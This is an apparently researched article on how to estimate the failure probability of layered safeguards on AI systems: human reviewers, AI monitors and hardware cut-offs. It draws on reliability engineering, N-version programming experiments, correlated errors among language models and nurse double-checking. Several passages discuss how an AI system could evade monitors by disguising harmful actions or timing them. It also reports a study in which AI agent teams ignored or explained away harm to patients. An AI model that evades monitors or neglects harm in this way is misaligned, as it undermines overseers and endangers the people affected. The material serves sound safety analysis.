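# Estimating the probability that layered human control of AI fails, and how confidence in hardware enters the sum

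## What is being estimated, and how the failure rates of layers combine

Human control of an AI system depends on safeguards: people who review what the system does, software that watches it, and sometimes hardware that can cut its power or its network connection. Each of these sometimes fails. Estimating how often they all fail together is a problem in reliability engineering, and engineers had worked on such problems for decades before anyone applied their methods to AI. The first large application was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as breaking a catastrophe into smaller events, giving each a probability, and combining these through a logical structure into one figure for the whole catastrophe.

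AI developers have adopted the engineers' strategy of defence in depth. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they combine safeguards so that the failure of any one matters less. The arithmetic for combining failure rates has spread more slowly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as still closer to prediction than to empirical science.

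### The event and its vocabulary

Control loss, the event whose probability is being estimated, means that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. The closest published definition is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which describes a state in which the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a narrower definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions, found no consensus, and proposed a scale from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

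The probability of "loss of control" depends on how the term is defined. An event that includes recoverable cases is at least as probable as one restricted to irrecoverable cases, so two people may publish very different figures even if they agree about every existing AI system.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control comes in levels and that one group may have it where another has lost it. That description is probably right, but a probability needs an event that either happens or does not, so somebody has to decide what counts as losing control. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that analysts define the event at the top of their calculation wrongly surprisingly often, which makes everything beneath it wrong too. It advises them to define success first, define failure as falling short of it, and specify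 both what goes wrong and when. The words "in time" in the definition of control loss set the time limit, so a shutdown that works an hour after the harm counts as a failure.

A *layer* is one safeguard, whether a person, a program or a device, meant to stop a dangerous event by itself. A *demand* is an occasion when the AI system is about to do something seriously harmful and something has to stop it. Most of what an AI system does creates no demand. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that a layer or a whole system fails when a demand arrives. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) defines it more exactly as the chance of failure on a *randomly selected* demand, which one can picture as the share of failures in an endless series of such demands. A layer's pfd therefore depends on the mix of demands it meets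 as well as on the layer itself. For example, a reviewer who misses one in ten staged attacks may miss a much larger share of real ones.

*Residual* risk, finally, is the risk left after every safeguard has been counted.

### Stacks and chains

The three-layer example is an invented system. A human reviewer reads the AI system's proposed actions and can block them, with a pfd of 0.1. A software monitor can also block actions without human approval, and has a pfd of 0.05. A hardware cut-off with its own sensor can disconnect the machine, and has a pfd of 0.001. These figures are also invented, and are round to make the sums easy to follow.

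Engineers would draw the example as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works down to its causes. Nearly all the junctions in a fault tree are AND gates or OR gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs, while the event above an OR gate needs only one.

```
Control loss on a demand
└── AND
    ├── reviewer fails to block the action      0.1
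    ├── monitor fails to block the action       0.05
    └── hardware cut-off fails                  0.001
        └── OR
            ├── stop signal never arrives       0.0004
            ├── switch sticks                   0.0005
            └── switch has no power to move     0.0001
```

The three layers form a *stack*, in which any one layer is enough to prevent the harm. Control is lost only if all three fail, so their failures combine through an AND gate. The parts inside the cut-off form a *chain*. The signal must arrive, the switch must move and the power must be on, so a single fault defeats the cut-off and the possible faults combine through an OR gate.

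The calculation starts with the chain. The cut-off works only if all its parts work, so its pfd is 1 − (0.9996 × 0.9995 × 0.9999), or 0.0009997. Analysts usually just add the fault probabilities, which here gives 0.001, because the error is negligible when the probabilities are small.

For the stack, the probabilities multiply if the layers fail independently:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000005 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

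That is one failure in 200,000 demands. Out of a million demands, the reviewer misses 100,000, the monitor misses 5,000 of those, and the cut-off fails on five of the remainder. This calculation requires 0.05 to be the monitor's failure rate on *the demands that the reviewer has already missed*, and 0.001 to be the cut-off's rate on demands that both have missed. Independence is the assumption that these rates equal the layers' failure rates across all demands. If the reviewer's 100,000 misses were mostly subtle cases, and the monitor missed half of them, the system's pfd would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times higher, even with the cut-off's failure rate unchanged.

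The quantitative case for layering rests entirely on the multiplication rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to defences against attacks on AI systems, with the same proviso that the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the result depends on independence. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰. If they always fail on the same occasions, the probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique.

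Whether a set of safeguards forms a stack depends on how they are connected. Suppose the monitor can only raise an alarm, the reviewer must then decide to act, and the cut-off operates only when the reviewer presses a button. The parts and their failure rates are the same, but now every step must work, so the pfd is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.999), or about 0.146. That is some 29,000 times higher than when the same parts form a stack.

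A fault tree also shows which combinations of basic faults are enough to cause the top event. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets. The example has three, each consisting of the reviewer's failure, the monitor's failure and one of the faults inside the cut-off. If the monitor shares a power supply with the switch, and actions go through unchecked when the monitor loses power, a supply failure disables two layers at once. The reviewer's failure and the supply's failure then form a cut set with a probability of 0.1 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁵, twice the earlier total. The system's pfd rises to about 1.45 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times the 5 × 10⁻⁶ that an analyst would report if the diagram left out the shared supply.

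A general weakness of the method is that a residual figure covers only the failures that somebody thought to write down. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, and that this assumption poorly fits language models working in open-ended settings with decision logic that nobody can read.

### From one demand to a year

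A pfd gives the risk per demand. Most people want to know the risk per year, and for that they need the number of demands as well. If the system fails with probability p on each demand, it survives one demand with probability 1 − p and survives n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 demands a year, the probability of failure in a year is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,000. Over ten years at the same rate, it is about 0.5%.

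When the result is small, n × p gives almost the same answer as the formula, but it overestimates the probability when n is large. At 100,000 demands a year, n × p is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.39. That many demands is more plausible for an AI system that runs as thousands of copies. We therefore can't judge whether a pfd of five in a million is low enough without an estimate of n, which may be harder to estimate than the pfd because it depends on how often the AI system attempts something seriously harmful.

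The formula also assumes that each demand is an independent trial with the same p. An AI system that learned from its blocked attempts would violate this assumption.

### A coin of unknown bias

So far every probability has been a known number, but in practice these numbers are uncertain too. Littlewood and Rushby use a coin to explain how this uncertainty differs from randomness. Nobody can predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they know about it. This is *chance uncertainty* (aleatory uncertainty, in the technical literature). If the coin may be bent, its owner is also unsure how often it lands heads. This is *knowledge uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty), and it shrinks with evidence, since a few thousand tosses would reveal the bias.

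Chance and ignorance of a fixed fact can look identical on a single toss. If half the coins in a box land heads nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, a coin drawn at random has a 0.5 chance of landing heads on its first toss, the same as a fair coin. But ten heads in a row has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for a fair coin and about 17 in 100 for the drawn coin, because half the time the drawn coin is one that nearly always lands heads. Ignorance of a fixed fact does not average out over repeated trials, since the same fact governs all of them.

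Layers have the same property. Suppose the reviewer's pfd is either 0.02 or 0.18, and the monitor's either 0.01 or 0.09, with even odds. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.05. Suppose too that both pfds depend on whether the AI system is clumsy or good at disguising harmful actions, which is unknown. Then the chance that both layers fail is the average of 0.02 × 0.01 and 0.18 × 0.09, which is 0.0082 instead of 0.005. The system's pfd rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, although no layer's average has changed and the layers would be independent if the AI system's skill were known. Littlewood and Rushby expect such links to be normal, because an assessor's beliefs about different parts of a system are seldom independent.

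### One cause, several failures

The shared power supply above is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several layers at once. Zio (2025) cites a standard case in lectures on the subject, the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Zio warns that analysts who leave out such dependent failures will grossly underestimate the risk.

Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. Finding coupling factors means looking for similarities between the items, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or room. The failures need not be visible or simultaneous. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes deficiencies that *would* have made components fail if they had been needed in its collection of common-cause event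 reports. Safeguards are idle most of the time, so a shared fault can be present in all of them for years before they are needed.

When the layers are copies of one another, engineers usually handle this with the beta-factor model, which needs only one extra number. A fraction β of a component's failures comes from causes that disable all its copies; the rest strike one copy at a time. If each copy has a pfd of p, the shared part is βp and the separate part is (1 − β)p. Two copies fail together either because the shared cause strikes or because separate faults happen to hit both:

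βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009, so the pair fails with a probability of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. With 5 per cent of failures shared, the pair is therefore about 51 times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent, when the probability would be 10⁻⁶. The first term accounts for almost all of the risk. A third copy does not change that term, so it reduces the total only to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

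In the three-layer example, with β at 0.05, adding a second, identical cut-off lowers the system's pfd about twentyfold, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. That makes the second device worth having, but an operator might have hoped for a thousandfold reduction, to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

β is the weak point because common-cause failures are rare, so assessors have little data and often rely on judgement or checklists. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions covering topics such as physical separation, staff training and diversity of design. Rausand reports that the answers yield a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the devices that carry out the action, which would include a cut-off switch. Over that range the pair's pfd runs from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, so the checklist answers can change the result ninefold.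 The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every copy or none, so with three copies it cannot represent a cause that disables only two.

It also doesn't fit the three-layer example directly, because a person, a program and a switch are not copies and have no common p to split. The sum still needs a term for shared failures, though. Suppose that on one demand in 100,000 a stolen administrator account can approve actions, silence the monitor and disable the cut-off. The system's pfd is then about 10⁻⁵ + 5 × 10⁻⁶, three times the original figure. Improving any single layer without removing this shared weakness can lower it by at most a third.

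The product 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 thus depends on three unstated assumptions. The first is that the layers fail independently, an assumption that experiments on separately written programs have undermined. The second is that someone knows the three failure rates for the demands that will actually arise. The third is that the hardware cut-off is what its makers say it is, has no design fault, and can't be changed by anyone, including the AI system.

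## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers once expected separately written programs to fail independently, and some designed safety systems on that basis. They used N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. If failures are independent, the system can be reliable even when no single version is very good, because the probability that several versions fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. One proposal had hobbyists selling versions by mail order. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two different programs, Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs for signals around Gothenburg, and engineers had proposed similar pairs for shutting down nuclear reactors.

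Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The task came from an aerospace company. A program reads simulated radar reflections, decides whether they come from a threatening object, and if so signals the launch of an interceptor. In the process it checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and it produces 241 true-or-false results in all.

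Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote one version. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program, because a common set would have filtered out faults that the versions shared. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's. The researchers estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of real use.

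Individually, the 27 programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the million cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, and if failures were independent, it would exceed 2.33 only about one time in a hundred.

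Joint failures varied widely between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures in a million inputs would be 0.3. There were 323, so version 20 failed on every input that version 8 failed on, and a stack of the two would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia version. Nobody could have predicted this difference between pairs from the way the students produced the programs.

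Some programs failed on the same inputs because their programmers had made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not equivalent in arithmetic of limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification caused neither mistake. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

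A shared mistake is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared failure, though. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made versions fail together on only eight inputs. Other joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. These failures had in common the input and the calculation it required.

### The objections and the reply

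Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the technique, and several former students repeatedly criticised the study. Knight and Leveson replied nearly five years after their first results appeared, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that the students, working without a prescribed method, had written poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually difficult. Critics also argued that better testing would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a later study, by Shimeall and Leveson, had found extensive testing unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. That is plausible, since someone who overlooks a case when writing a program may well overlook it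 when writing the tests.

The critics also argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when its versions make the *same* error. The reply was that the system has still failed if most of its versions fail, even if each fails differently. This distinction hardly matters for a stack of safeguards, because a harmful action gets through when a reviewer and a monitor both fail to stop it, even if they fail for different reasons.

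Avizienis and colleagues cited their own six-program study, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. But that is a count of faults, and the published papers included no test of whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test this in the experiment behind *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

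The strongest objection is that these were small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson conceded that it applies to all the university experiments. They answered it in part by noting that a participant with over ten years of professional programming experience had faults that caused failures on the same inputs as those of a student with no professional experience. They limited their conclusion to the one application. The tenfold excess of joint failures was measured on 27 radar programs, so an analyst should not use it as a correction factor for other systems.

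They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. A majority vote of three versions failed 0.00004 of the time on average, about 17 times less often than a single version. Multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted an improvement of more than 600 times.

### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program that fails on an input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Chance determines only which input arrives next. Each program therefore has a fixed set of inputs that it gets wrong, and the probability that two programs fail together is the probability that an input belongs to both sets.

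Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how large that overlap should be on average. They considered every program that a population of programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Averaging θ over the demands, weighted by how often each occurs, gives p, the mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a program.

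Now pick two programs at random and independently. On a *fixed* demand x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint pfd is the average of that square over all demands. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so the joint pfd is at least p². It equals p² only if every demand that can arise is equally difficult. If some demands are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers in this model never communicate or copy.

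Suppose that 90% of demands are easy, and each program fails on 0.001 of them. The other 10% are hard, and each program fails on 0.1 of those. Then

mean pfd = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

square of the mean = 0.00012

true joint pfd = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0010

The joint pfd is a little over eight times the product of the two programs' individual pfds. Almost all of the joint pfd comes from the hard demands. In a million demands, the two programs fail together about 1,000 times on hard ones and about once on an easy one.

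With the same numbers, a failure of the first program raises the chance that the demand is a hard one from 10% to 92%. The second program therefore fails on about 9% of the demands that get past the first, although its pfd over all demands is 1.1%. A third program would fail on about 10% of the demands that got past both. Each extra layer divides the risk by roughly ten, while an analyst who multiplied the pfds would expect a factor of 92.

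Improving the programs on easy demands barely lowers the joint pfd, which would still be 0.0010 if they never failed on those demands. Halving their failure rate on hard demands would cut the joint pfd to a quarter. If one demand in a thousand caused every program that anyone would write to fail, no number of layers could bring the pfd below 0.001.

### When deliberate differences help

The Eckhardt–Lee model draws both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two to come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for each demand. The joint pfd becomes

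P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If each method does well on the demands that are hard for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

The easy/hard example shows how much this could matter when we vary how many demands are hard for both A and B. In each case, 10% of demands are hard for A, 10% are hard for B, and the failure rates are the same as before.

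| Demands hard for both programs | Joint pfd | Compared with multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the same ones) | 0.0010 | 8.4 times higher |
| 5% | 0.00051 | 4.3 times higher |
| 1% | 0.00012 | equal |
| none | 0.000021 | 5.7 times lower |

Two programs with no hard demands in common fail together about 48 times less often than two with the same hard demands, although every program has the same probability of failure on demand, 0.0109. For two programs to fail together as rarely as multiplying their individual probabilities predicts, they can share only a tenth of their hard demands. Using a different programming language or supplier would not reduce the overlap that far if the difficulty lay in the problem itself.

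Both formulas also describe averages over programs that people might have written, but the owner of a safety system has one particular pair, which may resemble versions 8 and 20 or may never fail together. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that research had found no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation, so an assessor has to evaluate the pair as a whole.

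Testing two channels together is a slow way to establish how rarely both fail. In one of their examples, the two channels of a protection system have known probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) of 0.001 and 0.0005. If the channels failed independently, their joint pfd would be the product, 5 × 10⁻⁷. In 10,000 test demands, one channel fails ten times, the other fails five times, and they never fail together. An assessor who began by treating every joint pfd from zero to 0.0005 as equally likely could then be 95% sure only that it was below 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 360 times the product. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

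The three-layer example changes accordingly. Suppose that one harmful action in ten is well disguised. The reviewer misses 55% of the disguised actions and 5% of the rest, which averages to the original 0.1. The monitor misses 41% and 1%, which averages to 0.05. Together they miss

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.41 = 0.023

instead of 0.005. If a disguise makes no difference to the cut-off, the system's pfd is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the original 5 × 10⁻⁶.

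Disguising an action doesn't make a stuck switch or a lost power supply more likely, but it might affect the cut-off's own sensor. If the missing stop signals (0.0004 of all demands) all occur on disguised actions, the cut-off fails on 0.0046 of those actions and 0.0006 of the others. Its average is still 0.001, but the system's pfd rises to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 21 times the original. These figures still assume that one in ten actions is disguised, a proportion that an AI system could change in its own favour if it chose when to act.

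### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made programs easy to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting again with writing many versions of a program from one specification. A more pressing use of redundancy is to have one AI model monitor another, or several monitor the same system. The models then correspond to the 27 programs, and researchers have measured how similar their errors are.

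In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. The first covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On the second it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

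Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Having different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that two monitors differ.

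The 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A stack's pfd depends on how often both are wrong, so the 60% doesn't belong in the formula for a stack. A monitor that either blocks or allows an action has only one way to miss, so two monitors that both miss always agree. The high agreement still suggests that the models share causes of error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure closer to the one the formula requires. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is independently right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions. CAPA takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and divides the result by the largest possible excess. It is 0 for models that agree no more than independent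 ones would, and 1 for models that always agree.

For two monitors that each have a pfd of p and make yes-or-no decisions, a CAPA of k gives a joint pfd of

p² + k × p(1 − p)

This is the Eckhardt–Lee formula with the variance written differently. Suppose the three-layer example gains a second software monitor, also with a pfd of 0.05. If the two monitors failed independently, the system would become 20 times safer. With k at 0.1, both monitors miss 0.00725 of demands, and the system becomes about seven times safer. With k at 0.5, both miss 0.026 of demands, and the system becomes less than twice as safe.

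Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with capability but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that question difficulty explains the trend. The result is still consistent with the Eckhardt–Lee model, which counts a demand as "difficult" whenever many members of the population fail on it, for whatever reason. Models that learned from much the same text could fail on the same demands even if people did not find them difficult.

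The similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as right. A monitor could approve a harmful step for the same reason.

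Both studies used exam questions and models that newer ones have since surpassed. Their results make independence a poor default assumption for AI monitors, but neither study measured how often monitors miss the same harmful actions, so they don't provide a figure to use instead.

### Agents that check less when they work in a team

In the models so far, a layer's own pfd stays the same when other layers surround it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption by giving the same job to one AI agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

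In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

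Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and only about 5 and 1 with the other two models. Each figure comes from roughly 30 runs per arrangement.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists described in human bystanders in the 1960s. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents. When they saw it missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to 4 points. These behaviours account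 for 84% of the gap, but this does not prove they caused it, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them at random.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, though in a fault tree each reviewer would probably appear as an extra layer with a pfd of its own. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. They did restore the single agent's level of safety on this task by making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any file, and by having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

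The evidence is weaker on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 12 to 17 points with four of the models, but the gap was only 3 points with Mythos Preview, and the same three behaviours explained just 16% of the overall difference. All the models came from Anthropic. The teams were building software, so applying the result to agents that monitor another AI system is an inference.

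If it does apply, the calculation is wrong even when the layers fail independently. Engineers would measure the reviewer and the monitor separately, obtain 0.1 and 0.05, and multiply. Suppose each misses twice as many harmful actions when it is one safeguard among several, as can happen when people check each other's work. The system's pfd is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the original figure.

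## When one person checks another's work

The reviewer in the three-layer example misses one harmful action in ten, but that figure is made up. Engineers estimate real figures with human reliability analysis, which treats a person as a component with a failure rate. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which grew out of work on weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s. Swain and Guttmann (1980) adapted it to nuclear plants in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the final version of which appeared in 1983.

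### A failure rate for a person

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) explain how to estimate the probability of human error in a job. The analyst breaks the job into small tasks, looks up an error probability for each one, and multiplies it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the worker's experience. If an earlier error makes a later one more likely, the analyst raises the later one's probability again. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each sequence of events that ends in failure, and adds up the results to get the error probability for the whole job.

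The probabilities come partly from records of control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants, and partly from expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of forgetting a single spoken instruction at 0.001. An inspector who ticks off each item while looking at it misses a wrong setting with probability 0.01. That probability rises to 0.1 if the inspector looks at several items and then ticks them all off. Many of the ranges are wide. The chance that a maintenance worker ignores the written procedure, for example, is 0.3, with bounds of 0.05 and 0.9.

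SPAR-H, a simpler method derived from THERP, starts from only two base error rates, 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. Reviewing an AI system's proposed action mostly means working out what is wrong. If the reviewer has barely enough time, SPAR-H multiplies the 0.01 by 10, which gives the 0.1 used in the three-layer example. If the reviewer has time to spare, the multiplier is 0.1, and if there is too little time, SPAR-H treats failure as certain.

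High stress doubles the rate and a very complex case multiplies it by five. Together with the time pressure, that makes a multiplier M of 100, and 0.01 × 100 would mean that the reviewer always fails. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore replaces simple multiplication with

N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where N is the base rate. The result here is 0.50. The same reviewer could thus have an error rate of 0.001 on a quiet day and 0.5 on a bad one, and the bad days may well be those on which an AI system produces the most demands.

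### A second error after a first

Adding a second person would be very effective if the two erred independently. Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual". They define five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second person errs given that the first has. In the table, N is the second person's own error rate, and both people have a rate of 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance of a second error | With N = 0.01 | Both err |
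|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.000595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.00151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.00505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes a joint error six times as likely as it would be under independence. All five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, where the degree of dependence d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If both people have the same error rate, the joint probability is the same as in the formula for two AI monitors with a CAPA score of d.

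The checker's own skill matters little. At high dependence, a checker whose error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 still misses about 50% of the first person's errors. Reducing the dependence, d, would help far more.

The analyst chooses a level by considering how close the two tasks are in time and place, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels with someone checking their own tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same direction has high dependence on the first attempt. Adding it in the opposite direction has low dependence, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, the arithmetic is practically independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way as before.

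For long lines of checkers, SPAR-H also requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth. Suppose four people each have an error rate of 0.01, and the second has only low dependence on the first. The probability that all four err is then about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁸ if they were independent, and adding the fourth person only halves the risk.

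Supervision can be even weaker. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann consider a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve. The operator forgets with probability 0.001, and the supervisor fails to notice with probability 0.9, because operators so rarely forget that supervisors seldom check. The probability that both fail is 0.0009, which rounds to 0.001, so Swain and Guttmann advise giving the supervisor no credit. People overseeing an AI system could likewise become inattentive if it nearly always behaves well.

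### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide a well-measured test of human checking. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors.

Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 patients in a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, in which each nurse verifies the dose without hearing the other's answer. Nurses did this for only 1% of those doses. In 93% of cases they shared information as they went, so the second nurse often knew what answer to expect.

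A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observations with the patients' charts. Where policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with a check and 71 without. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, so most were probably not dangerous. The comparison is also imprecise because few nurses skipped the check. After adjustment, the data are compatible with odds of an error between 35% lower and 21% higher with a check. Where checking was optional, nurses who chose to double-check made fewer errors, 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. They may have asked for help when they had a particular reason for doubt.

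The hospital arguably never really tested independent checking. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, did so in a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, a pair of nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an enforced independent double check. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines.

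Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and independent double checks caught 77.7%. A single nurse therefore missed 33.7%. If two nurses missed errors independently, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The double checks actually missed 22.3%, about twice as many.

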